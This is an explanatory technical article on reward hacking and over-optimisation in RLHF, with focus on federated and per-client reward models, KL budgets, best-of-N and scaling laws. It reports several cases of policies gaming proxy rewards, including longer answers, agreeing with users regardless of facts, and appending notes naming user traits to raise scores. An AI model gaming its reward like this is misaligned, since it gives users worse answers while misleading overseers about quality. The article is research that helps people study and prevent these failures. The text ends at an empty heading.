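# Reward hacking and over-optimisation in RLHF when each client trains against its own reward model

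## How RLHF trains against a reward model, and why the score can mislead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. Training then moves the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces human judges, who are too slow and expensive to consult at every training step. Its score is only an estimate of human preference, based on a limited number of comparisons, so a language model trained hard enough on that score can end up giving answers that score very well but that people like less than its earlier ones.

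In standard RLHF, one developer gathers all the preference comparisons and fits one reward model to them. The alternative is to give each client its own reward model. A client is a user, group or organisation that keeps its own preference data and takes part in training. Whether separate reward models make reward hacking and over-optimisation more or less likely depends on how training uses the reward model's score and what makes that score misleading.

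### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the three steps that became standard. The OpenAI team started with GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to the same prompt. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number as a score. In the third step, they used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored more highly.

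The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired contests. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y to y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that either one is preferred is 50%. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% probability, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all comparisons. A model that gives both responses equal scores in every comparison has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, which is a useful baseline when judging small datasets.

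Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify only relative rewards, because the formula contains only a difference. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. Scores therefore have no natural zero, and the zero point can differ between reward models that two clients fit separately.

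### Raising the score

In reinforcement learning the language model is a policy, π: for each prompt it gives a probability to every possible answer. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy, usually the one from supervised fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers drawn from the new policy. Its unit is the nat. If the new policy makes its typical answers about twenty times as likely as they were at the start, it has moved about three nats. The penalty has two purposes, according to Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*: it deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned. The KL budget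 is the amount of divergence that the developer permits, and it serves as a measure of optimisation pressure.

The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes answers that score higher than expected more likely and the others less likely. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy, which keeps training stable.

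Best-of-N optimises against the reward model without changing the policy. The system samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting divergence is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N, so 64 samples give about 3.2 nats and 1,000 give about 5.9. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known fact about the penalised objective above. Its best policy is

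π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x). Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes a difference. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the comparisons:

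−log σ(λ log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − λ log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

Minimising the DPO loss trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The reward model is still there implicitly, as the log-ratio between the trained policy and the starting one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can over-optimise too.

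### Proxy reward, gold reward and what counts as failure

The proxy reward is the learned reward model's score, which training tries to raise. The gold reward is the standard the proxy stands in for, such as the considered judgement of the people whose preferences the developer collected. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward, without the improvement the reward was meant to track. Two familiar cases in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) are answers that grow longer without getting better and answers that agree with the user regardless of the facts.

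Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. The turning point is the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks. Some reward hacking can happen well before that point. For example, half of a policy's gain in proxy reward may come from padding and half from better content, and its gold reward will still be rising.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as occurring only when the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the starting policy did. Under that definition, a policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still higher than at the start does not count as reward hacking, although it is over-optimised in the sense used here.

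Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a much stricter condition. They call a proxy unhackable if no switch from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms of equal value, and the proxy rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic then earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but a lower true reward. They proved that when policies may act at random, the only unhackable proxies are constant rewards and proxies that order all policies exactly as the true reward does. Practically every learned reward model is therefore hackable in principle, so a developer needs to know how far training can go before the gold reward actually drops.

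### Measuring the turning point

Stiennon and colleagues had studied over-optimisation using human judges. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts against the same early version of their reward model, each with a different penalty strength, and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. Human comparisons were too expensive for the team to measure in detail how quality changed with optimisation.

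Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by using a reward model in place of people. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the gold standard. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by PPO, and scored the answers with the gold model at every stage.

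With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold reward R, measured as the change from the starting policy:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold reward climbs at first, and β how quickly the climb erodes. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N form from data up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they later ran the experiment to 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement-learning form very close to the start, where it has an infinite slope.

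One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored a sponge highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it scored a rambling description of a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge, so results for a single prompt do not follow the smooth curve that appears in averages over many prompts.

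Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed with the size of the proxy while β fell smoothly, so the early gain was much the same with a larger reward model but lasted longer. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable change in reward, so a KL limit in nats that is safe for one method is little guide to what is safe for the other. The KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that at any given KL the gold reward was no better with the penalty than without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

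Gao and colleagues' findings on dataset size matter most for clients with little data. More comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance, and larger models did not need much less data to improve on it. Repeating the same comparisons barely helped. With 2,000 comparisons, the validation loss was 0.686, against 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. α and β varied too irregularly with the amount of data for Gao and colleagues to state a law, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later fitted a joint law for data size and KL budget in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

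The figure of 2,000 comes from one experiment and may not hold in others. The researchers report that some of their internal results conflicted on whether larger models pass the threshold earlier. The labels also had none of the noise in human choices, and the proxies had the same architecture as the gold model, which may make them agree with it more than a reward model agrees with a person. The set-up also doesn't capture any gap between what people pick in a comparison and what they want. The general shape, a rise and then a fall, has stronger support because Stiennon and colleagues had already seen it with human judges.

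Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate how much fresh data would help. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one, the final gold reward is βd log k higher than with a single stage. This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that distances add up, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

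### A weak proxy, taken alone, only lowers the gain

A poor reward model need not make the gold reward fall, as the simplest model of selection shows.

Take one prompt and suppose that, across the answers the policy might give, the proxy reward P and the gold reward G are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. Measure each from its own mean in units of its own standard deviation. Then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · E,

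where E is a standard normal variable independent of P. Best-of-N looks only at P. The chosen answer has the largest P among N draws, and its E is still zero on average, because the selection had no information about it. The expected gold reward of the chosen answer is therefore

ρ · m(N),

with m(N) the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. For N = 64, m(N) is about 2.34. A proxy with correlation 0.6 then improves the gold reward by about 1.41 gold standard deviations.

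| N | KL (nats) | m(N) | Gold gain, ρ = 0.9 | Gold gain, ρ = 0.6 | Gold gain, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.77 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.34 | 2.11 | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.94 | 0.97 |

Every column rises because m(N) grows with N, so for any positive ρ more selection means more gold reward, however weak the proxy is. At ρ = 0 the gold reward stays flat, and it falls only when the correlation is negative. A weaker proxy needs more samples for the same gain. With ρ = 0.3 the system needs 64 samples to reach the gain that ρ = 0.6 gives with five. These are averages, so some individual answers do worse. With ρ = 0.6 and 64 samples, about one chosen answer in twenty is still worse than the policy's average answer.

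The proxy reward overstates the gain throughout. It rises by 2.34 standard deviations where the gold reward rises by 1.41. Gao and colleagues treat this shortfall as one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove a formula for the shortfall when the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. In that case, any rise in the proxy is part real improvement and part noise, in proportion to the variances of the gold reward and the noise. If the two variances are equal, half of the rise is real at every level of the proxy. A gap between the proxy and gold rewards is therefore not evidence of over-optimisation.

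The same structure appears in statistics when a researcher searches through many candidate results. In the Gaussian model of *The random analyst* (2026), ρ is the correlation between the search score and the sampling error of the reported result. At ρ = 1 the researcher is directly maximising the reported number, and at ρ = 0 the score is unrelated to the error.

One can also estimate the correlation by drawing answers from the starting policy, scoring them on both rewards and computing the sample correlation, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes. This requires gold scores for at least some answers. The estimate also covers only the kinds of answers the starting policy already produces, so it may not hold once training changes the policy.

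### What makes the gold reward fall

The Gaussian model assumes one fixed correlation over the whole range of answers. Real reward models are trained on a certain kind of answer, and optimisation produces answers unlike those. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons. The reward model learns that length is good, which is true within the range of the training data. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, past the point where more words help, and the score keeps rising. Checking the reward model on ordinary answers would not have revealed the error. Gao and colleagues attribute the falling part of their curves, the β term, mainly to failures of this sort.

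Laidlaw and colleagues saw the correlation break down in this way in five test environments, one of which was RLHF. In the RLHF test, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, and the two correlated on answers from the starting policy. Training on the proxy with no penalty reduced the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With a well-chosen KL penalty, it rose slightly to 16.81. It rose to 16.94 with a penalty based on a different divergence, which grows much faster for answers that the starting policy would rarely give. In their theory, the required strength of this second penalty is proportional to √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation under the starting policy. A weak initial correlation is therefore a reason to keep the trained policy closer to the starting policy, although it does not by itself cause the true reward to fall.

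Another possible cause is heavy-tailed error, where extreme values are rare but much more common than under a Gaussian or exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error and examines what happens as optimisation increases. If the errors are independent and light-tailed and the gold reward has no ceiling, relaxing the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy. It does this by very occasionally giving an answer whose proxy reward is far too high and otherwise behaving as before, so the gold reward ends up no better than at the start.

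Their measurements suggest that current reward models are not like this. The scores that one open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 ordinary model outputs looked roughly Gaussian. The researchers also searched for token sequences that would fool it. A policy that used the best of these one time in a hundred would have increased its KL divergence by 13.35 nats and its reward by only about 0.03. Kwa and colleagues add that light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but not certain, and that their guarantee requires errors to be independent of quality, which real errors probably are not.

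If the error is independent of the gold reward, a better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to be selected on the proxy, whatever the shape of the error's tails. Best-of-N can then lose an earlier gain and fall back towards the starting level, but not below it. So if a policy ends up worse than it began, like the one at 9.16, the errors must have favoured bad answers. The length example has errors of this kind, because beyond a certain point adding words raises the score and lowers the quality.

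Each client's reward model therefore has two properties to estimate, and it can do well on one and badly on the other. The correlation on ordinary answers determines how much a given amount of optimisation can gain. How the errors behave on unfamiliar answers determines where the gains stop.

### One gold reward for each client

Everything so far has assumed a single gold reward. This simplification was tolerable in the InstructGPT work because the contractors had passed a screening test, followed common instructions, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of the contractors, the models predicted the remaining fifth's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose data they were trained on. The team still described the result as aligned to the preferences of a specific group,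 mostly its labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

Clients may differ far more than that. A hospital may want every caveat spelled out in an answer that a software company would find bloated. Each client has its own gold reward, so a single trained policy has one gold curve per client, and those curves can peak at different points.

An average across clients can hide over-optimisation for one of them. In an invented example, ten clients share one policy. For nine of them the gold reward follows d(1 − 0.2d), and for the tenth it follows d(1 − 0.6d), perhaps because the shared reward model fits that client badly on unusual answers. The average over all ten peaks at 4.3 nats, with a gain of about one standard deviation, and a developer who watches the average would stop there. The tenth client's gold reward peaks at 0.7 nats, returns to its starting value at 2.8,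 and is half a standard deviation below it at 4.3, so that client is over-optimised for most of the range over which the average is still rising.

So over-optimisation has to be judged against each client's own gold reward. If the tenth client had its own reward model, the other nine clients' preferences would no longer affect its scores. But that model would have to learn from the tenth client's comparisons alone, and there may well be fewer of them than the 2,000 at which the proxy reward models of Gao and colleagues began to beat chance. It is not yet known which of these effects moves a client's turning point further.

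## Where each client's reward model enters the training loop

A server might merge a client's reward model with those of other clients, or use it as one of several that score the same policy's outputs. The client might instead keep its reward model and use it to train its own policy. The choice affects which errors the policy is exposed to and who is able to notice them. Several of these designs rely on federated averaging, which trains one model on data that stay with their owners.

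### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed federated averaging at Google with phones in mind. What people type is good training data for a keyboard's word predictions, but it includes private messages and passwords. Their method never uploads the text. Training runs in rounds of three steps:

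1. Broadcast: the server picks some clients at random and sends them the model's current weights.
2. Local training: each client trains its copy on its own data, usually for many small steps.
3. Aggregation: the clients send back their new weights, and the server averages them to get the model for the next round.

The average is w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k, where w_k is client k's new weights, n_k is its number of training examples and n is the total across clients. A client with 200 of 20,000 comparisons therefore counts for 1% in the average. Some later methods count every client equally.

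If every client takes a single step using all its data, a round equals one step of ordinary training on the pooled data. Taking more local steps per round reduces communication, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds by doing so. The clients' copies of the model also have to start from the same weights. When the team trained two digit-recognition networks on 600 images each from different random starting points, the averaged network performed badly. With a common starting point, it did better than either individual network.

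The method suits preference data because comparisons contain the user's prompts as well as their choices. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* that most users are unwilling to share these, and privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR may forbid training on them without consent. Keeping the data local reduces the exposure but does not remove it. McMahan and colleagues point out that in a simple model based on word counts, an update can reveal exactly which words someone typed.

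### Five arrangements

Developers can apply federated averaging to the reward model, the policy, part of either, or not at all. In the table, "failure" means over-optimisation for at least one client.

| Arrangement | Inputs | Steps | Output | Errors the policy can exploit | Who optimises | Who could notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pooled reward model | All clients' comparisons, on one server | Server fits one reward model and trains a policy against it | One policy | Errors of the pooled model, including those from averaging opposed preferences | Server | Server, if it collects new judgements from each client |
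| 2. Averaged reward models | Comparisons that stay with each client | Clients train copies of a reward model; server averages the weights and trains a policy against the result | One policy | Errors of the averaged model, some of which no local model may have | Server | Clients, once they see the policy's answers |
| 3. Separate judges | Local reward models; answers from the server's policy | Clients score the answers; server combines the scores and updates the policy | One policy | Errors that raise the combined score, above all those the judges share | Server | Server, where judges disagree; only clients, where judges share an error |
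| 4. Averaged policies | Local reward models; a common starting policy | Clients run reinforcement learning on their own rewards; server averages the policies | One policy | Errors of each local model between averaging steps | Clients | Each client, if its people judge the averaged policy |
| 5. Separate policies | A local or partly shared reward model for each client | Each client's policy trains against that client's reward model | One policy per client | Errors of that client's reward model | Usually the client | That client alone |

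Reward hacking is possible in all five arrangements, but they differ in whose errors the policy exploits.

Arrangement 1 is standard RLHF. The pooled model learns from the most data, which reduces its random errors, but more data cannot resolve a real disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A pooled model scores the two styles about equally and satisfies neither user. The policy then gets no useful guidance on tone, so an unrelated feature that slightly raises the score, such as length, can decide which answer scores higher. The server holds everyone's comparisons, so it can test the reward model separately for each client, but finding over-optimisation requires new judgements of the trained policy's answers.

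Arrangement 2 replaces the pooled model with one that the clients train by federated averaging. Wu and colleagues' FedBis method does this with a model that picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. If the local models have changed little from their common starting point, their scores depend almost linearly on their weights, so the averaged model's score is close to the average of theirs. After larger changes, the averaged model can give scores that none of the local models would give. This can help, and *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward-model design, cites earlier work in which averaging the weights of several reward models improved reliability on unfamiliar answers. The models in that work differed in their training conditions, but not in whose preferences they learned.

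Under arrangement 3, the local reward models stay separate. The server sends the policy's answers to the clients, then combines the scores they return into one reward for PPO. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) does this with local preference predictors called PluralLLM. Suppose one of ten reward models scores a strange kind of answer five points too high. The average score rises by half a point, and the maximum by up to five. The minimum does not change unless that model had given the lowest score. If all ten models make the same mistake, the average, maximum and minimum all rise by five points.

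The server can use the scores from clients' reward models to detect disagreement about an answer, but not an error that all the models share. The scores that training raises are also poor evidence of success. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) uses the same rewards for training and as alignment scores in its evaluation.

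Arrangement 4 moves the reinforcement learning to the clients, as in *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Each copy of the policy can exploit its own client's reward model until the next averaging step. Averaging then dilutes changes made in only one client's copy, while changes common to most copies survive. *FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2025) also averages locally trained policies, but each client uses several reward models, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A client that tests only its own copy before uploading it has not tested the averaged policy that its users will get. It can test that policy when it comes back, provided that people judge the answers instead of the same local reward model.

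Under arrangement 5, a client's policy exploits only the errors of that client's reward model. In the pure form, clients share nothing, so no one outside a client can notice a failure there, and each reward model learns from only one client's comparisons.

Several methods soften this by sharing part of the model. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) gives every client a shared base model and a private adapter, a small set of extra weights. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, which has 589,824 weights, the adapter adds 12,288. In each round, a client trains both parts on its own comparisons with DPO, then uploads only its change to the base for the server to average. Under DPO, the client's reward model is implicit in its policy, so it depends on both the shared base and the adapter. Other clients' preferences can therefore still affect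 the client's reward, even though it has its own final policy.

Jiang and Sarkar tested the method with five clients, each with 120 comparisons, on a model of about 82 million parameters. After 80 rounds, the clients' models agreed with about 75% to 85% of the comparisons, but they had trained on those same comparisons. The figures don't show whether any client's answers improved. Clients can also share just a starting point. In *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026), each client then adapts the model with 20 examples of its own.

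Whoever runs the optimisation also sets the KL budget. In arrangements 1 to 3, the server sets one budget for a policy that all clients share, even if their turning points are far apart. In arrangement 4, each client can limit its own copy, but someone still has to measure how far the averaged policy has moved. Only arrangement 5 lets each client stop at its own turning point, if the client can find it.

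### Decentralised and personalised are separate choices

A system is decentralised if the clients hold the data and do the training. It is personalised if it is meant to serve each client's own preferences rather than a combination of everyone's. Arrangement 2 is decentralised but not personalised, because no comparison leaves the client that owns it, while all clients get the same reward model and policy.

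Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) separate the two choices in an experiment in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*. They simulated 40 clients in four equal groups. Half of the clients preferred elementary explanations and half preferred PhD-level ones, and each half was split again over humour. They then measured how often a reward model predicted a client's choices on comparisons held back from training.

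| | One reward model for everyone | Reward models for different preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Central training | 50.45% | 92.20% (one model per group) |
| Federated averaging | 50.40% | 93.45% (after 10 training steps on each client's own data) |

The single reward model was almost equally accurate wherever the data was kept. No training method could have raised its accuracy much above 50%, because for every client who preferred one answer there was another who preferred the opposite. Personalising the reward model raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points in both rows. The clients were simulated and their disagreements unusually clear-cut, so gains with real clients may be much smaller. The experiment measured only how well the reward models predicted choices, and did not include training a policy against them.

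A central server that holds the data can train personal reward models, so they don't require federated training. This applies to both a dedicated reward model for each user and a single model that takes the user's identity as an input, which are among the options listed in *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025). *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes combining a large shared component, which a central system trains, with a small personal component, which each user can train locally.

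The policy can also train in a different place from the reward model. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the comparisons with the clients. Each client summarises its preferences as a short list of numbers, which the reward model uses to adjust its choices. The server then trains the policy with DPO, using the same numbers as an input. The targets are personal and the data stays private, but the server applies all the optimisation pressure.

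The label "personalised" can therefore mean different things. Fan and colleagues apply it to arrangement 4 because each client trains on its own reward, although the server sends every client the same policy. They add that clients may keep locally tuned parameters, which would make the method a form of arrangement 5.

### What clients can share about their rewards

*Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, October 2026) reviews how organisations can improve their AI agents together without exchanging private records. In its framework, each client has a utility, which it can observe only through real outcomes and human feedback, and an evaluator that estimates that utility. The utility is the gold reward, and the agent trains against the estimate, which is the proxy reward.

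In the setting the review describes, clients see real outcomes, but each sees only a few. The server can run a strong language model as a judge, but it does not see the outcomes, and such judges have systematic biases. Because clients' utilities differ, a single global evaluator may be wrong for every one of them. Yang and colleagues suggest splitting the evaluator into a large shared body and a small final part that stays with the client. Each client trains both parts on its own outcomes, uploads only the change to the body, and applies its own final part to the averaged body. Existing methods train preference models for language models across clients, but the review found none that does so for evaluators of an agent's whole course of action.

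A less resource-intensive proposal does not use the evaluators' weights. The server drafts several candidate reward functions, and each client reports how strongly each candidate correlates with its own recorded outcomes. The server keeps the candidate with the highest total. Very little information leaves the client, but the candidate with the highest total can still harm a client. With three clients, for example, a candidate with correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and −0.2 (total 1.4) beats one with a correlation of 0.4 for every client (total 1.2). In the Gaussian model of selection, the third client's gold reward would then fall from the start of optimisation. The correlations are also based on earlier agents' behaviour and may not hold after optimisation.

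Privacy measures can make failures harder to trace. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to reveal only the sum of the clients' uploads to the server. This protects each client's privacy, but Yang and colleagues note that it also makes what the clients share harder to check.

The review proposes that each client test every shared item, such as a rule or a skill, on held-out tasks and adopt it only if the measured gain in real utility is at least twice a statistical error bound. The client then has a chosen probability of ending up no worse off than if it had trained alone. For a single item and a probability of 95%, a client with 2,000 held-out tasks would need a measured gain of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A client with 100 tasks would need about 0.30, so clients with little data would reject many real improvements.

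## How much optimisation a small client dataset can support

The main reason to expect more over-optimisation when clients train separately is that each local reward model learns from fewer comparisons, so it makes larger errors that the policy can exploit. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, makes this argument and adds that one user's feedback tends to be narrow as well as scarce. It does not measure the effect, whose size depends on how quickly the useful amount of optimisation shrinks as the dataset gets smaller. Aouad and colleagues derived a law for this relationship, and in its simplest form the attainable gain falls slowly with dataset size.

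### One limit from the KL budget and one from the data

In their model, answering a prompt means selecting from a fixed stock of possible answers. Each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and is admissible for a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the future prompt. The policy receives the comparison results and the set of admissible answers, then picks an answer from that set. The starting policy picks without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ.

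Let Δ be the trained policy's average gold reward minus μ, and let K be its KL budget in nats. Then

Δ ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

with natural logarithms. The quantity p stands for how well comparisons carry over between prompts. At p = 1 every compared answer is a candidate for every prompt, and at p = 0.01 only one in a hundred is.

The KL divergence K from the starting policy limits the average reward gain Δ, however much data there is. Under the starting policy, the reward is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A standard inequality in information theory states that the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus log E[e^f], where E is the average under the old one. Taking f to be t times the reward above μ gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the bound tightest, gives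 Δ ≤ σ√(2K). For example, K is about 3.2 nats for best-of-N with 64 samples, so the average gain is at most 2.52σ with any reward model, and it is 2.34σ with a perfect one.

The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain however large the KL budget is. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the others, whose expected reward stays at μ. Any gain must therefore come from compared answers that are admissible for the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Even a policy that always chose the best of them would gain only the expected maximum of that many Gaussian draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) and grows very slowly with the number of draws.

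A policy can come close to these limits. Suppose annotators take √(2M) answers and compare every pair once. A client with 260 comparisons could rank 22 answers this way, using 231 of the comparisons. For each prompt, the policy then draws about e^K of the admissible ranked answers and returns the highest-ranked one, which uses at most K nats. As K and the dataset grow, the gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, this gain is below the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. The same law holds when annotators choose randomly under the Bradley–Terry model, although it may only show clearly with more comparisons.

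Up to constants, the attainable gain is therefore √min{log M, K}, so K should grow like log M. If K is much smaller than this, the client misses gains that its data could support. A much larger K allows more divergence, but the data can't support any further gain in reward.

The bound is flat beyond log(pM), so it does not on its own predict a fall in the gold reward. The proof assumes that the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of each answer's gold reward given the comparisons, and maximising such an estimate never lowers the expected gold reward. The fall occurs because a fitted reward model is not an ideal estimate. Past log(pM), further optimisation can gain nothing more from the data but can still exploit the model's errors, which lowers the gold reward.

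### What the experiment measured

Aouad and colleagues tested the law in a larger version of Gao and colleagues' set-up. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, supplied the gold reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison dataset and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They used the gold model's scores to label the pairs, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons.

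They trained ten versions of each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested every version on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. For best-of-N, they varied N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same sampled answers by e^(score/λ) to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ.

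For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with exact labels and best-of-N, the curve a + b√log M fitted peak gold reward with an R² of 0.992. Curves in √M and M fitted much worse, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571. A curve in log M reached 0.990, and the data were insufficient to distinguish it from √log M. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, statistical tests favoured √log M, with R² between 0.970 and 0.989.

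Aouad and colleagues report noisy-label runs only for the two smaller proxies. They drew each preference from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The fit was looser, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963, and log M fitted marginally better than √log M for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy.

The evidence for slow growth is therefore strong in this setting, but the exact form of that growth is less certain. The gold scores were not Gaussian either, and leaned towards low values on all four prompts examined. The law still fitted, which suggests that it does not depend closely on the scores being Gaussian.

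The fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The advice to let K grow like log M comes from the theory. The best-of-N runs went up to N = 8,192, which is only about 8.0 nats, so they could not have found a turning point beyond that. The researchers varied M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so their smallest dataset had 600 comparisons on two prompts. A client with 600 comparisons would probably have spread them over hundreds of prompts, and its reward model might generalise quite differently.

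These experiments did not train a policy or use human judges. Best-of-N and tilting only choose among answers that the starting policy already gives, whereas training can produce new kinds of answer. For example, *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PPO and a Bradley–Terry reward model to personalise answers, with about 18,000 annotated samples as the main dataset. The policy learned to add a short note after its answer that named the user's traits. The score rose sharply, but the answers hardly improved. The study did not vary the amount of data, so it cannot show that scarcity caused the problem, but the number of comparisons would not have predicted this shortcut.

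### Client datasets of realistic size

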